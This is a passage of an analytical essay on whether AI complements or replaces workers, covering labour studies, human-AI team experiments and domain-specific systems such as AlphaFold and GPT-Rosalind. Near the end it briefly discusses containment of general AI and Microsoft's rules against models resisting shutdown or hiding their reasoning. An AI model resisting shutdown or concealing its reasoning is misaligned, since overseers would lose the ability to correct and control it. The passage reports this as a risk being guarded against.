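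The elasticity of demand also changes over time. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, studied two centuries of American textile, steel and car manufacturing. Automation at first increased employment in these industries, because demand was highly elastic, and later reduced it, once customers had most of what they wanted. Someone with one shirt buys a second when cloth gets cheaper, while someone with a full wardrobe may not. Bessen shows in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that all three industries spent more decades adding workers than losing them. A rule that classed looms as complements would therefore have been right for generations and then become wrong, even though looms still did the same work.

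*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI workers entering a labour market and finds the same dependence on demand. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when elasticity is 1.5, but by only 0.7 points at 4 and 0.3 at 8, although AI does about a third of the work in every case. Firms put AI into new positions when they can grow, and otherwise into positions that people hold. An elasticity of 1.5 would have added hours in the electrician example, so demand must be more elastic to protect human work when AI fills a position than when it speeds up the person who holds it. At low elasticity, most of the loss comes from people whom firms never hire, so a rule against layoffs would not prevent most of it.

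Whether a company uses AI to assist its staff or to replace them can also depend on what other companies do. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models companies that can all use the same general-purpose AI for either purpose. Layoffs at one company leave its former employees with less to spend, which shrinks the market in which other companies could profitably use AI with a full staff. Under the paper's main assumptions, assisting staff is the best choice when AI has low or medium autonomy. With high autonomy, the best choice depends on what other companies do, and with still more, replacing staff is best whatever they do. This is mildly encouraging for a regulator, who cannot know how many people other companies will employ but can inspect how much a system does without approval.

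### Helping some workers at the expense of others

Demand for an occupation can hold steady while work shifts from some workers in it to others. The diagnostic assistant for aircraft mechanics helps juniors most, because it lets them do work that airlines used to reserve for senior staff. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that experienced mechanics may be right to worry.

Ride-hailing apps opened taxi work to almost any adult with a car, a phone and a driving licence. Taxi drivers had previously needed detailed knowledge of the streets and, in many cities, a costly permit. Far more people became drivers, while average earnings for taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67 percent of the American average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, although they think it gave millions of people work they preferred to their alternatives. Whether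 it helped drivers depends on whether "drivers" means the people who were driving in 2000 or the much larger number who joined them.

Other tools help one occupation by displacing a different one. Before the pulse oximeter, measuring a patient's blood oxygen took one person to draw the blood, another to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to read the result. Now a medical technician clips a device to the patient's finger, which makes the technician more useful but takes work away from the laboratory. Even the headset that guides an untrained person through aircraft repairs would probably make pilots more valuable, since their planes would spend less time on the ground.

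These gains can be temporary. When machines took over cotton spinning in Britain, cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, so the spinning machine was a substitute for spinners and a complement to weavers. Then factories mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century.

The same product can also be pro-worker or not, depending on how a manager uses it. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners with disabilities in the Pacific Northwest, reads their work orders, prompts them through each task, and checks the results with a camera. Amazon manages its Flex delivery drivers through a phone app that hires, monitors and dismisses them. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two are technically much alike. They call Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker and the Flex app not, because the two differ in "intention rather than technology".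 They don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses the Flex app.

### Gans's objection

Gans concludes that the pro-worker category is too unstable to build a policy on. His first argument is that the two halves of the definition, expanding what workers can do and making their expertise more valuable, conflict. A technology that spreads a capability makes it less scarce, which tends to lower its price. Gans observes that education does this too. Literate people benefited greatly from their skill when few others had it, and universal schooling ended that advantage. Under the five categories, schooling would count as expertise-leveling and get a mixed verdict, yet few people think it was bad for workers.

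Gans's second argument is that nobody can know in advance how a tool will affect workers. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI tool, still in development, that would use students' quiz answers to suggest how to group a class and what to teach each group. They write that it might make teachers more effective, and that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers". Gans thinks they hedge because the outcome can't be known. The same tool might let many more people teach well, which would help places short of teachers but be worse for the pay of those already trained. He would rather start by asking what the market gets wrong, as economists did with pollution.

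The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supports him with cases where the obvious forecast was wrong. According to AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), people expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers, but the machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Satellite navigation replaced map-reading but also made delivery apps possible.

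In an earlier review, *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans agreed with Acemoglu and Johnson that companies choose the direction of technology and that they choose differently where workers have more power. But he disputes whether anyone can sort those choices in advance.

### How much of the objection survives

The argument from the definition is the weaker of the two. A mechanic who learns to service spacecraft gains a capability that is also scarce, so both halves of the definition can hold, at least until many others have trained. Acemoglu and colleagues can also accept that schooling leaves some people worse off without opposing schools. One of their policy proposals, loosening licensing so that nurse practitioners, for instance, can do more of what doctors do, is itself expertise-leveling. But that means "unambiguously pro-worker" doesn't describe everything they want to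 encourage, and a regulator who relied on the label would reject some of it.

The three economists have offered some tests for predicting whether a technology will help workers or compete with them. In The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Autor asks whether the technology makes human skill more useful or less necessary. Johnson told MIT Sloan that what matters is whether people can do things that nobody had done before. These tests settle the extreme cases. For example, a headset that lets "any kid with a screwdriver" service an airliner makes training unnecessary, however many planes need repairs.

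Some AI tools are hard to classify as either helping workers or competing with them. The US patent office has given its examiners an AI search tool that finds earlier inventions in seconds, where the old software took hours. The examiners' judgment becomes more valuable if they spend the time they save on deeper comparisons, but the office may need fewer of them if they only get through the same work faster. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool pro-worker only tentatively, even though almost 80 percent of examiners had used AI search by June 2024. If they can't be sure about a tool already in wide use, a regulator has little chance of classifying one that is still being designed.

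Telling whether a technology has displaced workers or given them new work is much easier than predicting which it will do. *Tasks at work* divides American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace, and follows them from 1980 to 2016. In groups that lost 10 percent of their tasks to automation, wages fell by 12 percent relative to other groups, and hours per person fell by 8.2 percent. In groups that gained 10 percent in new tasks, relative wages rose by 8.5 percent and hours by 26 percent. Together, automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent of the change in wages between groups. So the distinction between displacing people and giving them new work is real and has large consequences. But measuring it required 36 years of data on what happened to workers, and no such data exist for a product before its release.

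The best reply to Gans is to work sector by sector instead of classifying products. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is hard to target complementary work "in the abstract", and propose starting with health care and education. American governments pay for 92 percent of school spending, and their insurance programmes pay for 43 percent of health spending, so the government is often the customer. A school authority that buys a teaching tool also decides how many teachers to employ. It doesn't have to predict whether the tool will complement teachers, because it can make the tool complementary by keeping its teachers and giving them smaller groups. But this depends on a staffing decision, which a later government short of money could reverse without changing the software.

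A policy needs more precision when its mistakes do more harm. Autor speaks of steering AI "modestly", and a rough category is good enough for that, since a grant for the wrong tool wastes only the grant. A mistaken prohibition can block the next tractor or let through the product it was meant to stop. Gans's objection is therefore much more damaging to a ban on AI that competes with people than to the economists' own proposal. A ban could use features that an inspector can check, such as whether a system acts without approval or whether its operator needs training. Those tests would cover the repair headset and an AI system that runs a laboratory alone. They would be of little use for ordinary tools, because a cable stripper passes both and can still shrink the trade.

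A government worried about gradual disempowerment can track the combined effect of all these products without judging each one. Labour's share of income is a natural measure, because automation lowers it, new tasks raise it, and better tools leave it roughly unchanged. In American manufacturing it fell from 74 percent of value added in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016, while in the whole economy it fell from 58 to 52 percent. A government could spend more on encouraging new tasks when the share falls. But the share falls only after workers have lost some of the bargaining power they would need to get the government to act.

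## Whether people remain useful partners as AI improves

An AI can also go from helping people to competing with them as it improves. An assistant that suggests tests to an aircraft mechanic makes the mechanic more valuable only while the mechanic still contributes something the assistant can't. A regulator who classified the assistant correctly would have to reassess it after every upgrade, and might eventually find that the mechanic no longer added anything.

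### How the partnership ended in chess

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which he and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, each consulted a computer. Such human-computer teams became known as "centaurs". In 2005 a chess website held an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones. They were far weaker players than the grandmasters but very good at choosing which positions their programs should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a computer and a worse method.

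Chess programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a player who overruled a top program was usually choosing a worse move. Tournaments for teams of humans and computers mostly died out, so the end of the partnership is hard to date exactly. It lasted somewhere between ten and twenty years, close to the fifteen years that Licklider's Air Force study group allowed for using human-machine partnerships in general. For much of that time, computers alone were already better than any human alone, but people remained useful until they could no longer tell which of the computer's moves were mistakes.

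Chess is unusually easy for a machine to learn. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times to learn what wins. In medicine, a doctor can notice things about a patient that nobody has typed into the computer, and no one can treat the same patient twice to compare the results. Partnerships between doctors and AI may therefore last much longer than those between chess players and programs did.

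### What experiments on teams have found

Many studies of AI assistance compare people who have AI with people who don't. An employer who could use the AI without people would also want to know how well it performs alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), a fairly large gap, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever partner was better alone.

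The shortfall came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 on these tasks, but better by 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work usually includes some routine filling-in, which a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

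The relative ability of the two partners mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the team beat them both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. One group of researchers had used the same set-up for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73 percent correct | 81 percent | 90 percent |
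| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 percent correct | 55 percent | 69 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places. A travel website that gave its human moderators this AI would catch many more fakes. If it then dismissed the moderators and relied on the AI alone, it would judge another four reviews in every hundred correctly and save their wages. As AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, where the AI is more accurate alone than with a person.

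Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, which barely overlapped with the earlier review. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested AI alone, teams fell 0.35 short of the better partner. Roughly, an average team result would beat 70 percent of results from people alone, but only 36 percent of results from the better partner.

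The shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. If AI working alone has improved faster than people's ability to work with it, current teams may do worse by this comparison.

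Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because they examined many features of the experiments separately and some would look important by chance. The finding is still encouraging for supporters of complementary AI, since only three experiments in the 2024 review had divided the work in advance.

The 2026 review is itself an example of people and AI dividing work. AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The three researchers set the question and the rules, then checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. This resembles the partnership Licklider described. The agents made the researchers far more productive, but they also did work that the researchers might otherwise have hired assistants to do.

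### Whether better design can keep people useful

David Autor, one of the economists behind the pro-worker proposal, and James Manyika, a Google executive, argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that many tools fail as partners because their makers designed them as replacements. In their main example, MIT researchers gave radiologists predictions from CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. The tool alone was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

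CheXpert lacked the medical histories and conversations that radiologists use to interpret a scan, so the tool and the radiologists each had information the other lacked. But a radiologist who disagreed with the tool could not ask for its reasons and could only accept or reject its answer. Autor and Manyika contrast this with a cockpit's head-up display, which shows the plane's path on a transparent screen while the pilot flies. Airlines have found that pilots using the display damage fewer tails and tyres on landing than automatic landing systems do, although the display automates less.

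The display also keeps pilots in practice. In 2009 the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 iced over and the autopilot disconnected. The crew had little recent experience flying by hand, and they stalled a plane that was otherwise working. A hospital that keeps radiologists in case the AI fails could have the same problem if the radiologists no longer read scans themselves.

Good design can probably turn some losses into gains, but it may not help once the AI can do the work without the person's knowledge. Autor and Manyika limit their case to work that AI can't yet fully automate, and they agree that collaborating with a car's gearbox would be ridiculous. In August 2025, they expected that AI would not be ready to replace experts for most of the following decade. That forecast already looks too long for programming, where agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a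 day or more.

Someone concerned with safety might keep a person in charge even if the results are worse. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that beating people alone is a useful standard where law, ethics or safety prevents full automation, and AI assistance does well by that standard. But patients would get worse care than the AI alone could give, and the gap would grow as the AI improved. Suleyman's plan for medicine already faces this problem, since Microsoft's diagnosis system has outscored unaided doctors on difficult cases. A doctor also isn't a good safeguard if they overrule the system when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

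### Why people might keep working when AI is better at everything

Comparative advantage gives a reason to expect people to keep some work even if AI does every task better. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can design 100 circuits or teach 10 lessons, while a person can design 1 circuit or teach 6 lessons. If the person teaches for an hour, the AI can teach 6 fewer lessons and use the 36 minutes saved to design 60 more circuits. So the person adds far more by teaching than by designing, and both sides can gain from dividing the work this way.

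*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses a version of this argument that compares people to ants. Even a vastly superior AI might trade with the ants, because doing work they could do would take time away from its other work.

But the argument also limits what the person can earn. If an AI-hour is worth $1,000 in its best other use, and nobody can get more AI-hours, an employer would pay up to $600 for an hour of the person's teaching. If the employer can rent another AI-hour for $1, they would pay at most 60 cents. To earn $30 an hour, the person needs AI-hours to cost at least $50. Comparative advantage guarantees the person something useful to do, but the pay may not cover food and rent.

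The most a person can be worth to the AI falls further if the person needs supervision. Suppose the AI spends 0.1 hours explaining and checking each hour of the person's teaching. The person then saves only 0.5 AI-hours and is worth at most $500 in the first case. If supervision takes 0.6 hours, the person saves nothing. The result was worse in the fake-review experiment, where people made the final answers less accurate. The theory works only when people can do separate tasks without harming the AI's work, which is consistent with the better results of teams that divided their tasks.

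People's pay therefore depends heavily on whether AI-hours remain scarce. New data centres and competition between AI companies push the price of AI-hours down, while new uses for AI push it up. A government could keep AI-hours scarce by capping total computing capacity, which would support wages without anyone having to decide which products compete with people. But better software would still get more AI-hours out of the same chips, and the cap would make AI more expensive for hospitals as well as for firms that want to replace their staff. Limiting only the size of training runs would not have the same effect, because companies could still run many copies of each permitted model.

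### Restrepo's long run

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyzes an economy in which computing power, or "compute", can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential to continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may not be essential for future growth and may never ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

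Wages in this economy settle at the value of the compute needed to do the same work, so the ceiling from the teaching example applies to everyone. Restrepo also finds that total output eventually grows in proportion to compute and labour, while labour's share of income falls toward zero.

This can happen without a fall in hourly pay. Suppose people work 100 hours and each hour still replaces 0.6 of an AI-hour, so together they do the work of 60 AI-hours. Their share of income is then 60 ÷ (60 + the number of AI-hours).

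| AI-hours in the economy | People's share of income |
|---|---|
| 60 | 50 percent |
| 600 | 9 percent |
| 6,000 | 1 percent |
| 60,000 | 0.1 percent |

If each AI-hour keeps producing the same amount, people earn the same hourly pay in every row, and they could be comfortable in the last row if that pay was good to begin with. But pay falls if the AI becomes more efficient. If an hour of a person's work came to replace only 0.06 of an AI-hour, the person would earn a tenth as much relative to the price of AI.

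This weakens the case for preserving jobs as a way to prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have influence because institutions can't run without them. In Restrepo's economy, people may all have jobs, but growth does not need those jobs and a government could collect nearly all its revenue from other sources. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe this result in *Discussion* as one in which AGI can separate economic growth from human labour. Comparative advantage could therefore keep people employed even as they lose the influence that employment now gives them.

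Restrepo's result depends on AI that can do all valuable work. Aguirre proposes to stop anyone from building such AI, which could prevent this outcome if everyone complied. A policy that only encouraged pro-worker products would leave other companies free to build such AI.

### What had happened to employment by 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to look for early signs that AI was replacing workers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

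They found no widespread loss of jobs. But between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, as in the simulation of AI workers in *Displacement Is Endogenous*.

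Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude to separate uses of AI that automate work from uses that complement it. Among the youngest workers, each additional standard deviation of automating use was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percentage points. Complementary use was associated with a rise of 2.4 points among workers aged 41 to 49. This is some of the best evidence that the difference between helping and competing matters in practice, although simpler comparisons using newer Anthropic data gave mixed results for complementary use.

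The age gap may come from what people know. A graduate's knowledge comes largely from books and written procedures, which AI can also learn from. Experienced workers know more from practice, and AI seems to complement that knowledge for now. Nobody can predict from the payroll records how long that will last.

AI may not have caused the whole gap. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts this to 9 points. Controlling for remote work and interest rates as well leaves 8 points, which could be chance. The gap is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research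 suggesting that working from home makes firms less willing to hire young people. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work alone, the difference fell only from 18 points to 15.

A French study from October 2026 found a similar pattern. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations after November 2022 and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The gap was smaller for older workers. According to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, fewer people were also leaving permanent jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo likewise found that AI had affected hiring more than existing jobs.

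In November, however, Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a wider slowdown. Something besides AI must have affected French hiring too, since it fell even in the least exposed occupations. A general slowdown is a weaker explanation for the American gap, because young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations. But the ADP sample includes only firms present throughout the period, and these tend to grow faster than average.

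AI's total effect is not yet known in any of these countries. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) attributes this to the short time since the technology arrived and the modest number of firms using it. The evidence supports a narrower worry about the future supply of experts. Autor and Manyika warn that AI can take over the tasks through which research assistants, surgical residents and pilots learn their professions. A firm that stops hiring 22-year-olds can still employ experienced people for many years, but if nobody trains their successors, the partnership between people and AI could end for lack of capable people before AI has learned everything they know.

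### Work that people want a human to do

Restrepo's ceiling on wages does not apply when customers want a person, because no amount of compute can supply one. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, yet human championships attract sponsors and large audiences. Parents may similarly want human teachers, and patients may want a human nurse beside them even when a machine has made the diagnosis.

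Demand for work that people want a human to do could be large. If AI makes food, clothes and software very cheap, people may spend much more of their income on the company and attention of others. But this demand would have to grow enormously to replace the work that people do now. American workers received 52 percent of national income in 2016. If AI took over all other work, they would keep that share only if customers spent at least 52 cents of every dollar on work that they wanted a human to do. Most of the money might also go to a few stars, as in chess, where millions play but few can make a living from tournaments.

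Preferences can change too. People became emotionally involved even with ELIZA, so some may accept a machine as a teacher or companion. Someone who grows up with an AI tutor may not share their parents' preference for a human one.

The kinds of jobs left to people matter as much as the number. A government could easily survive a strike by musicians or waiters, though it would be unpleasant. If a country had automated its courts and its army, its citizens could have little power even if millions of them worked as entertainers and carers.

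## Scientific and medical systems built for one domain

A narrow AI system can take over its own task completely and still leave everything else to people. Chess programs, for example, made human advice on chess moves worthless but did not replace people in other work. The simplest way to confine AI to one domain is therefore to build it for that domain from the start. The best-known example is AlphaFold in biology, a field where general-purpose models have also begun to do the specialists' work.

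### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 common kinds as a letter. A user of AlphaFold 2 (2020) enters the letters for one protein. The software searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines them up. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch when the chain folds, since a change in only one would spoil the fit. A neural network uses these clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, then calculates where the atoms go. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

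DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over several decades. If someone typed DEARCLIENT into it, AlphaFold would return the shape of a chain of ten amino acids, because each of those letters stands for one. It could not be instructed to write a letter to a client, since it produces only coordinates and confidence scores. To make it do office work, developers would have to replace its inputs, outputs and training data, which amounts to building a different system.

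AlphaFold's typical error in a 2020 protein-structure prediction competition was about the width of an atom. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (Kyro, Qiu and Batista, 2025) describes such predictions as nearly as accurate as experiments. AlphaFold 3 extended prediction to groups of molecules that fit together.

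A biologist can't learn everything about what a protein does from its shape. *ProCyon* (Queen, Calef and Zitnik, 2024) still called predicting a protein's role in the body an open challenge. AlphaFold also can't reliably predict whether a newly designed protein will bind to its target, which is usually what a drug designer needs to know. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which each problem contains five similar designs. AlphaFold 2 had predicted with high confidence that all five would bind, but only one did in the laboratory. OpenAI chose the designs to make the test hard, so this result isn't AlphaFold's general error rate.

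Newer narrow systems have moved from predicting proteins to designing them. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* presents a model that does both, and several university and company laboratories have tested its designs. The Institute for Protein Design's *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025) announced a system that generates a new protein to bind a given DNA molecule. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* reports that up to 63.5 percent of its designs bound in laboratory tests. These systems cover more of molecular biology than AlphaFold 2 did because researchers deliberately trained them to, and none of them learned unrelated work such as accounting.

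### Humanist superintelligence

Suleyman wants to keep this advantage in far more capable systems. In November 2025 he set up a "superintelligence team" at Microsoft to build such systems, which he calls humanist superintelligence. He argues that a general system that keeps improving itself would be hard to contain. Every company and government would have to contain it indefinitely, and he says he has met nobody with a reassuring explanation of how. He thinks a series of domain-specific systems with limited autonomy poses "less severe alignment or containment challenges".

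AlphaFold supports Suleyman's position. It can't make plans, search the web or copy itself, so its owner doesn't need to worry that it will resist being switched off. Suleyman also accepts that this kind of safety means giving up some capability to keep control, which he called a "very tough tradeoff" in an interview for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025).

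The applications Suleyman proposes fit the argument less well. One is medical diagnosis, which is at least a single profession. Another is clean energy, in which he includes new materials, batteries, electricity grids, carbon removal and fusion. The third is a personal companion for everyone, which would help people learn, get things done and cope with the mental load of daily life. A companion that can help with whatever happens to someone during the day needs nearly the full breadth of a general-purpose model. Suleyman says the systems "tend towards the domain specific", which allows for such a companion, but the safety claim depends on how domain specific they actually are.

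### What did the diagnosing in MAI-DxO

Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis. He says it solved 85 percent of the diagnostic puzzles it attempted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors "max out at about 20%".

Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described the test in June 2025. They turned 304 of the journal's cases into a kind of interview. The doctor or AI system started with a short summary of the patient, asked questions or ordered tests, each with a price, and finally had to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model held the full case file and released only what the doctor or system requested.

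The 21 doctors in the comparison were generalists from the United States and Britain. They got about 20 percent right on average without being allowed to consult colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI, so Suleyman is wrong to present that figure as a ceiling. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, and in a hospital a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist. The test also included no healthy patients, so it can't be used to estimate how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. A result of 85 percent against 20 is still impressive, but it mostly compares the system with generalists working alone on cases they would usually get help with.

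MAI-DxO is software that makes a language model play a panel of doctors, including one who lists likely diseases, one who chooses tests and one who argues against the leading diagnosis. It is therefore not a medical model in the way that AlphaFold is a protein model. The headline results used o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which diagnosed about 79 percent of the cases correctly on its own. The panel raised this to 85.5 percent at its most accurate setting, while a cheaper setting got 80 percent right and cut the cost of tests by about 70 percent compared with o3 alone. The software also improved the results of general-purpose models from Google, Anthropic and other developers.

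So nearly all the medical ability came from a model that could also write software or draft a contract. Microsoft had restricted how the model was used, but anyone with access to o3 could give it a different job. The safety argument that works for AlphaFold doesn't apply here, because the same model could run both a hospital's diagnostic system and a system that nobody can easily contain. MAI-DxO is good evidence that AI can help with hard diagnoses, but it provides no evidence that a system built only for medicine could do so.

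### What Microsoft built afterwards

By September 2026 Microsoft AI had a family of its own models. The latest, according to the menu on the web page for its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, were a reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1, a coding model, and models for images, speech and transcription. None is a medical system. Microsoft describes the coding model as "agentic" and advertises the reasoning model partly by its score on a software engineering test. The image and transcription models are fairly narrow in the kind of data they handle, but people in any profession could use them.

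Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, said in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) that the team is building its own frontier models, which compete with the most capable models available, and tuning them for particular industries. Its long-term mission is to make Microsoft self-sufficient in AI. Tuning a general model for hospitals may well make it better at medicine, but the model starts with the broad capabilities that Suleyman's containment argument was supposed to avoid.

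Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for these models on September 14, 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide models from 2027 onward (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts in an interview with Reuters (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft forbids models to resist being shut down or hide their reasoning (GeekWire, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft also asked the public to comment on its proposed limits on training and deployment (Daws, 2026, *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*).

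Microsoft needs a rule against resisting shutdown, which AlphaFold does not, because it expects to build models that could resist. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also suggests this, since it has the company check its most advanced models for signs that they could undermine human control or do expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. These precautions are sensible for general-purpose models, but they mean that Microsoft is relying on good behaviour and testing, whereas Suleyman's essay had also promised safety from a limited domain.

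The code also has a gap. It applies to Microsoft's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*), but o3 belongs to OpenAI. If Microsoft sold MAI-DxO as Nori and colleagues tested it, the code would not cover o3, which did most of the diagnosing.

### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's life sciences model. OpenAI made the June 2026 version by further training GPT-5.5, then its flagship general-purpose model, on biological data. OpenAI says this version is about as capable as GPT-5.5 outside biology, and the scores in its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* show that it is somewhat better within biology.

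| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry, the work of turning molecules into drugs | 27.5 percent | 25.1 percent |
| Long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 21.6 percent | 20.4 percent |
| Predicting how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result | 63.2 percent | 55.8 percent |

Specialising the model added between one and seven percentage points on these tests. GPT-5.5 had already learned most of the relevant biology in its general training. GPT-Rosalind also keeps GPT-5.5's ability to write code and operate other software, so it can carry out an analysis as well as suggest one. OpenAI has added strength in one field without removing any elsewhere, so the system is not limited to one domain, although its name suggests it is. Removing the other fields, for instance by filtering them out of the training data, would be a separate task.

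The specialised model is also riskier than GPT-5.5 in its own field. OpenAI trained it to answer advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 would refuse, though it should still refuse to help make weapons. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on controlling who can use it. Organisations must show that they do legitimate research and can keep the model secure, and since September 2026 eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply. This may be a reasonable way to limit misuse, but the protection comes from checking customers rather than from specialisation, because the dangerous knowledge is part of the model's field.

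An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4b micro, came closer to being a specialist. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes how the company took a smaller version of the general-purpose GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences. Scientists at the biotech company Retro Biosciences used the model to redesign proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. More than 30 percent of its new versions of one protein worked better than the natural one, compared with less than 10 percent in typical searches. OpenAI started from a general model to make use of its existing knowledge, so even this fairly narrow system depended on a broad one being built first.

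### General models that design proteins

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. The announcement, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, included laboratory tests against five target proteins. GPT-6.2 analysed each target's shape and designed the shape of a small protein to fit it. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked which candidates to test. The laboratory tested 322 proteins, of which 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets.

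Eighteen of the 35 successful designs bound the same target, and only one bound the hardest target, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a narrow design system, reported a 19 percent success rate. The two experiments used different targets and methods, so the rates don't show which system is better, but they give no reason to think that GPT-6.2 had overtaken specialized systems at this task.

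On other tasks, the general models already matched or beat narrow systems. In a computer test of building a protein around a required feature, 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The general models remained weak at predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's task. Narrow systems also keep an advantage in some work with DNA, as GPT-Rosalind did much worse than a simple, freely available program at designing DNA sequences that particular proteins attach to.

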